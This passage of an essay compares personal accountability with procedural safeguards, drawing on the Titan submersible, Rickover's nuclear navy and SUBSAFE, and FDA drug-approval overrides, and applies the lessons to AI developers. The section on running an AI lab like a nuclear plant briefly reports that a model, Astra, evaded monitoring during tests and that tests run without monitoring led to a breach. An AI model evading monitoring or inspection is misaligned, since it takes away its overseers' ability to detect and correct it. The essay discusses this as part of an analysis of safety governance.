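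Engineers elsewhere in the industry were worried too, and in March 2018 more than twenty of them signed a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. They had hoped to send it through the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, but the society decided that its rules did not allow this. Rush saw a draft anyway. He telephoned the chair of the society's submarine committee, and the two men "agreed to disagree", according to the society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023). The signatories had no power over Rush.

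Only one warning stopped an expedition, and it came from someone whose approval Rush wanted. In spring 2019 Tony Nissen, the engineering director, refused to approve the first hull for dives to the Titanic. He testified that he had also declined to pilot it, telling Rush "I'm not getting in it" (Fortune, 2024). Rush scheduled more test dives, and a pilot found a crack about four feet long during an inspection before one of them.

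OceanGate fired Nissen that July. By Nissen's account, Rush told him that two directors thought he should have known the hull was unsound, that either he or Rush had to go, and that "It's not going to be me". Rush cannot give his side, but if the account is right, he was able to pass the blame to the person who had objected. When a later engineering director left in early 2023 because of safety worries, Rush did not fill the post, so nobody that season held the job from which Nissen had been able to refuse.

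### The same risk and two estimates

In April 2019 Karl Stanley, who builds and pilots his own submersibles, joined Rush and two others on a dive to 3,760 metres in Titan's first hull. They heard loud cracks on the way down and, as they neared the surface, what Stanley called "a grand finale of cracking sounds", GeekWire reported. Stanley and Rush had both risked their lives in the hull and heard the same noises.

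Stanley and Rush drew opposite conclusions from the hull's noises in their emails (Stanley and Rush, 2019, *Extracted Emails Mr. Stanley in exchanges with Mr. Rush, OceanGate*). Stanley was sure that one area of the hull had a defect, and wondered only whether it would "fail catastrophically or not". Rush replied that the noises might be "merely characteristic" of the material and that he needed more data. Stanley recommended about fifty dives before taking paying passengers. Rush answered that American aviation rules require only 25 hours of test flights before an experimental aircraft carries passengers. He promised to "shut down the company, before I will operate an unsafe sub".

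A personal stake could not settle this disagreement. A pilot, like the executive weighing the $100 million test programme, acts on his own estimate of the risk, however much he stands to lose. If he believes his chance of dying is 1 in 100,000, he may well dive even if the true chance is 1 in 20.

His stake does give him a reason to check his estimate, but that reason is weakest when he is overconfident and most needs the check. If he thinks a scan of the hull has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a fatal flaw, the scan is worth at most one ten-thousandth of what he stands to lose. A colleague with the same stake who put the chance at 1 in 20 would value the scan 500 times as much.

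Rush reasoned this way in the January 2018 meeting, according to a partial transcript published by the U.S. Coast Guard. When Lochridge asked why OceanGate wasn't scanning the hull, Rush said a scan would miss small flaws and acoustic monitoring would warn him "way before it fails". His evidence was a one-third-scale model that had failed at 6,500 pounds per square inch, after sensors had shown at 4,500, he said, that it was going to fail. The pressure at the Titanic wreck is about 5,550 pounds per square inch.

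That was some evidence, but it came from crushing a model, whereas Titan's hull would have to survive many dives. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that the monitoring could help staff judge the hull's condition between dives, but was not designed to predict a collapse during a dive. Seven seconds before Titan imploded on its last dive, the crew sent a routine message about dropping weights.

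A personal stake can also lead people who judge the risk more accurately to stay away. Concern for his own life made Nissen careful, so he stayed out of the submersible, while Rush, who was more confident, went down in it. Rush's presence may have reassured his passengers, but it was good evidence only that he believed the hull was safe. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the US nuclear navy, also went on his submarines' sea trials, but he had strict procedures to rely on as well.

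The same reasoning applies to the hope that AI executives will be careful because a global catastrophe would kill them too. An executive who thinks such a catastrophe is practically impossible has little reason to delay a release, however much she wants to live.

### Was Rush mistaken or reckless?

A reckless person knows a risk is serious and takes it without good reason, while a mistaken person thinks the risk is small. If Rush was reckless, even the threat of death did not make him careful about a danger he recognised. If he was mistaken, he may have been careful by his own standards, and the more doubtful assumption is that a careful leader catches what a procedural safeguard would catch.

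Some of Rush's conduct suggests that he sincerely but mistakenly believed Titan was safe. He told the 2018 meeting that he had no desire to die and that diving in Titan was "one of the safest things I will ever do" (Luck, 2024, *OceanGate boss claimed 'No-one is dying under my watch'*). He was recording the meeting, so he may have chosen his words for the record. But that December he dived alone to 3,939 metres, which is hard to explain unless he trusted the hull. A traveller on one of his expeditions told Fortune (2023) that Rush held long planning meetings and recommended *The Checklist Manifesto*, a book about preventing errors. The same man also saw a "cocky, self-assured" side to him.

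The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that flawed analysis had left OceanGate "unaware" that Titan needed to come out of service after the 80th dive. The U.S. Coast Guard was harsher, writing that the company had not reviewed the readings, had misunderstood them or had wilfully ignored them. It thought that spotting the trend in the hull's noises required little expertise.

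Other evidence suggests that Rush was reckless. He had his crew fasten Titan's 3,500-pound front dome with four bolts instead of eighteen because it was quicker, and in 2021 the bolts broke as the crew hauled the vessel aboard. Lochridge testified that in 2016 Rush drove another submersible into the wreck of the Andrea Doria and refused to give Lochridge the controller until a passenger shouted, according to GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing*.

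Rush was also not fully candid. He made his promise to Stanley four days after the pilot found the crack in the first hull, but did not mention the crack. OceanGate then told customers that it had cancelled the 2019 expedition because of problems with the support ship.

Rush seems to have believed that Titan's hull would hold, but he was probably reckless in removing people who might have shown him that he was wrong. An outside body with the power to stop Titan from diving would have protected the passengers from both his mistake and his recklessness.

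### Penalties that came too late

The U.S. Coast Guard investigators said that if Rush had lived, they would have sought to revoke his mariner's licence and asked for his case to go to the Justice Department under a law that makes captains and executives criminally liable for some deaths at sea. They would also have recommended investigating OceanGate for civil penalties, which exist to make a company comply in future, but the company had permanently stopped operating.

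The accident also killed a 19-year-old travelling with his father. OceanGate required passengers to sign a liability waiver that mentioned the possibility of death, but went through it with them only after they had paid and travelled to the port. The estate of a French explorer who died on board is seeking $50 million, and Law360's *OceanGate Claims Explorer's Estate Withholding Critical Docs* reported that the two sides were still disputing evidence. Even if the estate wins, it may struggle to collect. OceanGate was asking employees to postpone their pay months before the accident, so it probably already lacked the money to pay a claim of that size.

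Some of the penalties could have been imposed before anyone died, because they were for breaches of duty. Titan had carried paying passengers since 2021 without the inspection certificate that US law required. A Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate had warned Rush in 2017 that his plans would be illegal. Rush replied that he would register the vessel in the Bahamas and dive in international waters. He never registered it anywhere, and the authorities did not stop him.

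### One failure among many dives

This case shows that a leader who stakes his own life can still make a fatal mistake, but not how often that happens. Investigators examined Rush's choices because Titan imploded, and they don't hold hearings on builders who dive safely in their own submersibles for years. The good safety record of classed submersibles doesn't show how much inspection helps either, since companies that submit to inspection may be more careful to begin with.

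Like OceanGate, Stanley carried paying passengers in submersibles that no outside body had certified. By his own account they had "many issues and incidents", but he limited the risk by testing them extensively. He made 49 dives in his first submersible before taking a paying passenger. In his second, he took a paying passenger to 1,000 feet on the ninth dive but waited until the 128th to take one to 2,000 feet. His stake may well have made him careful, and he acted on that caution by running a long series of tests. OceanGate tested Titan's final hull in a pressure chamber and on 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it began taking passengers to the Titanic, at 3,840 metres.

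## The US nuclear navy: named responsibility on top of strict procedure

Like Stockton Rush, who died in his own vessel, Admiral Hyman Rickover went to sea in vessels he was responsible for. He ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982 and sailed on the first trials of nearly every ship it powered. His organisation, Naval Reactors, oversees the design of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers and sets the rules for running them. By 2003 those reactors had run for a combined 5,000 years or more without a reactor accident, according to the Navy. Naval Reactors is the best example for believers in personal accountability, because Rickover preached it for decades and organised his staff around it.

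### Responsibility that nobody can give away

Rickover told Congress in 1961 that responsibility can belong only to a single individual, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*. In the longer text in Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, he says that people who share responsibility with others have as much of it as before, and that they cannot escape it through delegation or ignorance. He adds that unless you can "point your finger at the person who is responsible" when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible.

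Twenty years later, in *Doing a Job*, a speech at Columbia University, Rickover explained how he had applied this. When he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, separate men were in charge of design, production, maintenance and money. Design mistakes turned up in production, and production mistakes in maintenance. He put one man in charge of all the work on each kind of equipment. He also objected to the military's habit of moving officers every few years, because they left before the results of their work appeared and could blame their predecessors for whatever went wrong. Bovens's term "orphaned decisions" describes the same problem.

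Knowing whom to blame gives little protection by itself. NASA knew Mulloy was responsible for the shuttle's boosters, and TSB knew Abarca was responsible for its supplier. Rickover also made sure that the responsible people were competent and that he heard about their problems. He interviewed every officer who applied to the programme, often harshly, and turned many away. Ships' captains, laboratory heads and his representatives at factories and shipyards had to report problems straight to him in plain English, so that no manager in between could soften the news. About forty people reported to him directly.

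This is good support for Tsetis's claim that leaders who feel exposed make sure bad news reaches them early. But Rickover was not especially exposed. Nobody could have made him pay for the damage from a reactor accident, and the main thing he stood to lose was his job. His example is better evidence for choosing a leader who is already conscientious than for making one careful with threats.

Rickover also thought that responsible people needed checks. "All work should be checked through an independent and impartial review", he said in the same speech, because even the most dedicated people make mistakes. Although he was a very careful leader, he didn't expect to catch every mistake that a procedural check would. He wanted his staff to argue for views they opposed, and to put important decisions in writing so that others could later see which facts they were based on.

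### Procedures that protect a refusal

A responsible person can prevent an accident only if she can say no and not be overruled. Lochridge said no to Rush and lost his job within days. Naval Reactors' procedures make it easier for both the people who run the reactors and the director to refuse.

Officers spend about a year in classrooms and on training reactors before they join a nuclear ship, and then must qualify again on the ship's own reactor. A captain who is short of staff cannot put an unqualified officer in charge of the reactor. The qualified people on watch also understand the reactor plant well enough to recognise a dangerous order and explain what is wrong with it.

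Written operating rules put the burden of argument on whoever wants an exception. Crews run the reactor from detailed manuals that they cannot change themselves, and anyone who wants to depart from a manual must ask Naval Reactors. An officer who refuses to depart from it doesn't have to prove that doing so is dangerous. The night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers were left trying to prove that launching was dangerous.

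That request goes to people who don't command the ship. Admirals in the fleet decide where a submarine goes and when it must be ready, but Naval Reactors decides what is technically acceptable for its reactor. An admiral under pressure to get a ship to sea therefore can't relax the reactor rules, and an engineer who refuses to relax them isn't defying his own commander. Examiners from outside the ship also test each crew regularly with drills and written exams. A crew that fails may have to stop running its reactor until it has retrained, even if its captain is confident in it.

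The director needs protection too, since the Navy's leaders may want a ship that he considers unsafe. Rickover also held a post in the civilian agency responsible for nuclear energy, and Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover’s Final Testimony to Congress*, a sympathetic account, argues that because of this second post only the president could dismiss him. But he had no fixed term. From 1964 he was past the normal retirement age and needed repeated extensions, which his allies in Congress helped him get. In January 1982 Rickover told a congressional committee that the Secretary of the Navy wanted him out within three to six months, and this time the president agreed.

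When Rickover left, President Reagan signed an executive order that gave each of Rickover's successors an eight-year term and made them answer to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Congress later made this law. A director can therefore refuse a request from the Navy without being famous or having friends in Congress. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such protection from the leaders whose releases it reviews.

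### The loss of USS Thresher

Nuclear submarines had a perfect record until 1963, according to Bowdoin College's *Rickover's Testimony*. On April 10 that year, USS Thresher, the newest and most advanced of them, sank during a deep test dive off New England with 129 people aboard. A naval court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses in eight weeks. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* describes twelve secret volumes of evidence, but the court could not establish the exact cause.

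*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the accident. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed and let in seawater. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the power to drive itself upwards. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

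Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During her last stay in the shipyard, staff tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were bad. But the yard was testing on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning that the work must not hold up the ship, so these results could not keep her in port.

Rickover was responsible for the reactor, not for those pipes. He told Congress that the loss resulted from how the Navy designed, built and inspected its ships, and he persuaded members that his own standards should apply more widely. His argument had some merit, but his organisation also made a change after the loss. It shortened the time that crews needed to restart a reactor after a shutdown, because a cautious restart procedure could leave a sinking submarine without propulsion.

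### Evidence that does not depend on who signs

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. The programme covers only what keeps water out and gets a flooding submarine back to the surface. Within that scope, the Navy certifies each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing, and keeps the certificate valid through every later repair.

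Certification requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a record of the material in a valve or the result of a pressure test. Workers sign to certify that they followed the requirements, and someone independent checks the records. Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Neither Kilminster's fax for Challenger nor Abarca's assurance to TSB's board would have met this standard, because each offered a manager's word where the evidence was missing or incomplete.

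Before a submarine can go to sea for trials, these people must be satisfied:

- The programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule as well as safety, collects the evidence against a formal checklist.
- The technical authority, a separate group of engineers, sets the requirements and approves any exception to them. Each engineer with this power holds a written warrant for a particular subject and is accountable for decisions in it.
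- The submarine safety office, which is independent of both, audits the work and approves the package.

A senior official then resolves any dissent, confirms that everyone concurs, and certifies the submarine. The Navy repeats the review after the trials, before allowing unrestricted operations. At NASA, Mulloy managed the booster programme and could also waive the launch constraint on the boosters. Under SUBSAFE, however, a programme manager who wants an exception has to convince a technical expert who is not responsible for the schedule.

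Engineers and workers still sign for specific decisions and tasks, so they remain personally accountable. But their signatures are useful because they are attached to records that an auditor can check. Some audits examine one submarine, and others examine the organisations that do the work, including the Navy's own headquarters.

SUBSAFE has also drifted. In the mid-1980s, after a series of faults and bad audits, a group of senior engineers reviewed the programme, and the Challenger accident in January 1986 made their review more urgent. They found that past success had encouraged complacency and that people had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals instead of requirements. Vaughan described much the same drift at NASA, but the Navy found its problem without losing a submarine.

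### What the record of losses can prove

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, but only one in the forty years after SUBSAFE began. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It did not have SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine has ever been lost.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years, so luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. But the Navy changed much else over that time. Thirteen of the sixteen sank before the end of the Second World War, and many of those were primitive boats. The Navy lost the other three between the war and SUBSAFE, a rate that would have produced about seven losses in forty years. Cochino sank after battery explosions and fire, and Stickleback after a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE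 was meant to prevent. Only Thresher was lost in the kind of accident SUBSAFE was meant to prevent, and one loss is too few to establish what would have happened without the programme.

The loss of Scorpion complicates the record further. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed, but experts still dispute why the submarine sank. The Navy was also still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after the programme began.

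The Soviet navy is a rough comparison from the same period. It lost at least three nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 1989 and had several serious reactor accidents, so the American record did not come automatically with the technology. But Soviet designs, shipyards and crews differed in many ways, and nobody can say how much of the gap SUBSAFE or Naval Reactors explains.

It is even harder to separate Rickover's effect from that of his procedures, because his reactors had both from the start. The period after he left is more informative. Naval Reactors kept its safety record under directors who were little known outside the Navy, and SUBSAFE never had a leader like him. Good procedures seem to have kept working without an exceptional leader, but the Navy's experience includes no example of an exceptional leader succeeding without good procedures.

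### The Columbia board's comparison

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and its report that August compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE.

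The board found that the Navy seldom waived its safety requirements, while NASA waived its own more easily. The shuttle programme controlled the engineers and safety staff who were supposed to check it. Naval Reactors encouraged dissent, and when nobody dissented, it expected its managers to ask critical questions themselves. It had also trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident, which NASA had not used in the same way to teach its new engineers.

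The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, endorsed this in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges* and pointed out that the Rogers Commission and others had made similar recommendations before. NASA already had information about the alternative. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) records that a NASA team began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 and reported on it that December, six weeks before Columbia was lost.

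Gehman wanted NASA to have an established process through which staff could raise and settle safety problems, rather than rely on better leaders. In remarks reported by SpaceNews, he said that once cost and schedule pressure returned, the agency should not depend on top managers to "snatch victory from the jaws of defeat". John Barry, another board member, said in a transcript published by the Department of Energy that the board had not wanted to stop at identifying the person at fault. This is a useful corrective to Rickover. Pointing a finger at the responsible person may be necessary, but an organisation that does nothing more leaves the next person in the same position.

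The comparison is limited because the board chose the Navy's programmes for their success and did not look for organisations that had similar procedures and failed anyway. A shuttle was also more experimental than a production submarine is. Still, the board was comparing specific practices, and at least two of them, easy waivers and safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme, had mattered before both shuttle accidents.

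### One man, high costs and no customers

Rickover's dominance had its own dangers, because he needed oversight too. In 1981, during sea trials of the submarine La Jolla, he took charge of a test in which the crew briefly lost control and the vessel plunged towards its depth limit. The Navy blamed his handling of the test. He was 81, and few people aboard could overrule him. Four years later the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme.

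Naval Reactors also largely regulates itself, because the Navy's reactors, unlike commercial nuclear plants, do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In that respect the programme resembles an AI company that writes and enforces its own safety framework, and its record suggests that self-regulation can work. But it differs from such a company in that its director has a long term and answers to two departments, and it makes no profit from putting a ship to sea early.

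High standards are also expensive. The Navy retired all nine of its nuclear-powered cruisers by 1999, largely because they cost too much to run. Congress can decide that submarines are worth the money, and the Navy has no customers to lose to a cheaper competitor. Rickover held to his standards despite serious competition from the Soviet Union, but he did not risk bankruptcy if he fell behind.

Strict procedures are possible in a young field. Critics can also point out that reactor technology is now mature and its physics well understood, but this was less true in 1955, when the first nuclear submarine went to sea. However, AI developers change their systems much faster than the navy changed its reactors. Rickover soon abandoned the liquid-sodium reactor he had tried in the second submarine and standardised on water-cooled designs, which let his staff refine the same rules for decades.

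### Running an AI lab like a nuclear plant

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework before he resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the failures are becoming more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted him as saying that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures".

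The former OpenAI employee called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one human mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company's sprint from launch to launch kept it from taking enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

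The comparison with SUBSAFE is strongest for the equipment around a model. Before a dangerous test, a developer could require objective evidence that the test environment is isolated, that the monitoring software is running, and that somebody can stop the test. An engineer with no stake in the schedule could check each item. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so a rule like SUBSAFE's would have kept those tests from starting, however confident the responsible leaders were.

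The comparison with the Navy is weaker for the model itself. Engineers can specify the pressure a weld must withstand, but nobody has a comparable specification for a model that will not deceive its users. Unlike a weld, a model can also evade inspection, as Astra sometimes did when testers told it to evade monitoring. The Navy can spend years building a submarine that will serve for decades, while OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra. A company that was alone in adopting the Navy's pace could lose its customers to a faster rival, so Robinson's proposal would be easier to follow if a regulator imposed it on every developer.

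Robinson put more weight on culture than on particular rules. Sullivan also stressed the Navy's safety culture, and described annual training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. But he attributed that culture to non-negotiable requirements and audits as well as training. To copy the Navy's approach, an AI company would have to adopt its attitude to safety and also give someone the power to stop a release, which is harder.

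The Navy learned partly by trial and error. It created SUBSAFE only after Thresher sank, and changed the safety criterion 37 times in the next eleven years. AI developers can borrow the Navy's separation of powers and its insistence on evidence, but they will have to work out most of their own requirements, preferably by learning from failures as limited as the Hugging Face breach.

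## Officials who may overrule a review in writing

The Navy's submarine safety programme allows an exception only if an independent engineer agrees. Governments often use a looser rule that lets one official go ahead despite a missing safeguard or an unfavourable review, as long as they sign a written decision. The signature is supposed to make the official think twice and to make clear later who decided.

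This is close to what the hypothetical chief executive offered when she released her model and said she would take responsibility. But officials who use such rules leave records, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), British ministers and American agencies that use AI have all done.

### Eteplirsen and a vote of seven to six

About one boy in 3,600 has Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease in which the muscles lack dystrophin, a protein that protects them from strain. The boys gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. In 2015 the American company Sarepta Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve eteplirsen, a drug meant to help about 13% of boys with the disease produce a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA had not yet approved any drug for the disease.

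Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before it has proved that patients get better. The company must show that the drug changes a laboratory measure, here the amount of dystrophin in muscle, and that the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. It must then confirm that benefit in another trial.

The increase in dystrophin was tiny. In the main study of 12 boys, muscle samples taken after about three and a half years contained on average 0.93% of the normal amount, including any present before treatment. In a second study, the drug added an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount, and only one of 12 patients gained more than 1%. The main study also did not show a benefit on a walking test. The FDA's reviewers unanimously recommended refusal. In April 2016, before the second study's results arrived, an outside advisory committee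 voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's centre for drugs, overruled them. In June she had told Sarepta to expect approval within four business days if the second study showed "a meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The results disappointed her, but on July 14 she signed a memo in favour of approval. She argued that research linking dystrophin levels to symptoms was too unreliable to set a minimum, and that amounts anywhere below 10% of normal were likely to matter.

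Ellis Unger directed the office that would normally have made the decision. He accepted that some patients might benefit, but thought Woodcock had given no reliable evidence that such a small increase was reasonably likely to help. He later wrote that the approval was "simply a judgment call by Dr. Woodcock", according to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta's DMD Drug*.

### Reviewers who stopped arguing

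Unger appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. A board led by Luciana Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist, first examined how Woodcock had reached her decision. Borio (2016) reported in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* that Unger had an adequate chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered all the evidence. But the board found her early involvement troubling. She had leaned towards approval since 2014, and on May 4, 2016 she told the reviewers that she disagreed with them before seeing even drafts of their final reviews.

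After that, most of the reviewers gave up. When Woodcock circulated a draft of her memo in July, only three people sent comments, and only one, John Jenkins, criticised her reasoning in any depth. Another reviewer knew the research she cited very well but kept quiet, believing Woodcock had already decided.

Opponents of substituting accountability for safeguards predict that objectors will give way sooner once a leader takes personal responsibility for a decision, and this case is fairly good evidence that they do. Woodcock's draft contained arguments that some of the reviewers had never seen, and the people best able to test those arguments mostly did not test them. The reviewers had already recommended refusal in writing, however, and Unger went on to challenge an official two levels above him.

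The appeal board did not test them either, because it could judge only the procedure. It pointed out that nobody except Woodcock had formally reviewed the scientific dispute, and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". It urged Califf to examine the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Borio added that she personally found the evidence inadequate.

Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he wrote that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. CQ Roll Call reported that he also thought it inappropriate for a political appointee to change her decision. That worry is reasonable, because politicians who choose which drugs to approve could do more damage than one stubborn scientist. But his deference meant the one person who could have reversed the override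 declined to judge it.

### The cost of refusing a drug that works

Woodcock also made the best case for allowing overrides. She told the advisory committee that regulators try hard to avoid approving drugs that don't work, but often give little thought to the opposite mistake of refusing one that does. Patients bear most of the harm from that mistake, because a boy who loses muscle while he waits for another trial does not get it back.

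Suppose that a drug has a probability p of working, and that it would do an amount of good B if it works and an amount of harm C if it doesn't. On average, approval does more good than harm if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C)

If a working drug would do nine times as much good as a useless one would do harm, approval is the better choice whenever the drug has more than a 10% chance of working. Reviewers who expect blame for bad approvals but not for mistaken refusals will probably demand a much higher chance. A senior official willing to take the blame can correct that bias.

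Woodcock's critics thought the harm was larger than she did. Eteplirsen appeared safe, but it required weekly infusions, and Borio worried about the risks of the permanent catheters some boys would need. Unger feared that families would abandon other treatments. The approved dose was also probably too low, and the reviewers wanted Sarepta to test doses several times higher. In any case, the law requires that a benefit be reasonably likely, and few people would describe a 10% chance that way.

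Woodcock also gave the board a reason that was harder to defend. She said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Califf accepted her assurance that she had based her decision on the science, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*.

The confirmatory trial of eteplirsen should have settled who was right. Fortune (2016) quoted Woodcock as saying that the FDA eagerly awaited it. Nearly eight years later, it was still unfinished. Marks noted in *Center Director Decisional Memo* (June 2024) that three of the four drugs of this type on the American market, including eteplirsen, still lacked a completed confirmatory trial. The trial of the fourth, viltolarsen, was complete but did not show a significant benefit.

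Until such a trial ends, nobody can fairly hold Woodcock accountable for being wrong or credit her for being right. The override did not obviously harm her career, since she became the FDA's acting commissioner in 2021. It apparently prompted one senior official who had worked on the review to resign and another to retire, according to Undark's *FDA Documents Reveal Depths of Internal Rancor Over Drug's Approval Process*.

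### Two overrides for one gene therapy

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his reviewers twice over Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne. Elevidys is a single infusion of a virus that carries instructions for making a very short version of dystrophin. In a trial of 41 boys aged 4 to 7, treated boys did not score significantly better than boys on placebo on a 34-point movement scale. An advisory committee voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval in May 2023, but the reviewers recommended refusal.

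In an earlier *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks agreed with the reviewers about the trial as a whole. But among boys aged 4 and 5, those who got Elevidys gained an average of 4.3 points, compared with 1.9 for those on placebo. This age group included only eight treated boys, and Sarepta had not planned to test it separately. Marks found the result convincing enough to approve Elevidys in June 2023 for boys aged 4 and 5 who could walk.

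Peter Marks excluded older boys partly because the infusion can leave antibodies that prevent a patient from receiving a better gene therapy later. He told Sarepta that the age limit was not negotiable, according to Pink Sheet's *Elevidys' Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER's Peter Marks Told Sarepta*. The FDA published his memo the day after the approval, BioPharma Dive reported.

Whatever one thinks of the evidence, Marks overruled the review roughly as an accountable official should. He explained where he agreed with the reviewers and where he didn't, limited the approval to the group for which he had an argument, and relied on a larger trial that was due to report within months.

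That trial, with 125 boys, failed its main test. Sarepta had designed it to detect a difference of 2.2 points on the movement scale. The actual difference was 0.65 points, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24). The reviewers again recommended refusal. In June 2024 Marks overruled them again and extended the approval to nearly all patients aged 4 and over, including those who could no longer walk.

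His argument was respectable for boys who could walk. Treated boys improved by 0.64 seconds more than the placebo group in getting up from the floor (p = 0.0025) and by 0.42 seconds more over ten metres (p = 0.0048). The FDA had already accepted the time to get up from the floor as the main test of another Duchenne drug. The trial's plan listed ten outcomes, but multiplying both p-values by ten to allow for that gives 0.025 and 0.048, which are still below the usual limit of 0.05, so the improvement may well be real.

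Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who directed the office of clinical evaluation, disagreed in the FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, and her superior, Nicole Verdun, concurred. Fashoyin-Aje wrote that the secondary results could suggest a hypothesis but could not establish a benefit, because the trial had not been designed to rule out chance across so many comparisons. She would have explored another trial in the boys most likely to benefit. She added that Marks's decision made such a trial "highly infeasible". Families have little reason to risk a placebo when they can get the treatment from their doctor.

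Her objection was strongest for patients who could no longer walk, none of whom took part in the 125-boy trial. Marks relied on dystrophin measurements from eight such patients and arm tests from six, with no placebo group. He also did not return to his earlier concern about antibodies. The advocacy group Public Citizen later described both approvals as examples of what FDA leaders should avoid.

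### Deaths and a partial reversal

In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to suspend distribution of Elevidys after three people died, apparently of acute liver failure. One had received an experimental therapy that used the same type of virus to treat a different disease. The other two, teenagers who could no longer walk, had received Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused, then paused all shipments, and the FDA soon let it resume supplying patients who could walk. In November 2025 the agency added its most serious kind of warning, about liver damage. It also removed patients who cannot walk from the approved use, reversing the most weakly supported part of Marks's second override.

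The reviewers had not predicted the deaths. Fashoyin-Aje considered the known risks acceptable and objected because nobody had shown a benefit. Still, if Marks had followed her advice, patients who could not walk would mostly have received Elevidys in clinical trials, where fewer would have been exposed and doctors would probably have watched them more closely. By the time the FDA acted, Marks had left; the health secretary forced him out in March 2025 in a dispute over vaccines, not Elevidys.

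Marks's two decisions suggest that signing a decision does not reliably make an official more careful the next time. The better evidence he had promised was disappointing, and he then approved the treatment for more people.

### British ministers who must order it in writing

The British government uses written overrides to protect public money. The top civil servant in each department, the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer, who answers directly to Parliament for how the department spends. The procedure works like this:

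1. The accounting officer checks a proposal against four standards. It must be lawful, proper, good value for money and feasible.
2. If it falls short, the officer tells the minister, and they try to fix it.
3. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written order, known as a ministerial direction.
4. The officer then carries out the order, but the minister bears responsibility for it, as the Institute for Government explains.
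5. The officer sends the papers to the National Audit Office, which audits spending for Parliament, and the government normally publishes the direction.

The officer therefore doesn't have to win the argument or resign over it. Northern Ireland has a similar rule, and *Ministerial directions*, from its Department of Finance, describes the "acid test" as whether the officer could justify the spending if asked.

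The government's default since 2011 has been to publish directions unless they must stay confidential, according to its official list, *Ministerial Directions*. The officer shares a confidential direction with the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explains when publication might be possible, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. A minister confirmed in March 2026 that the government does not publish information about confidential directions, so the public cannot count them (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

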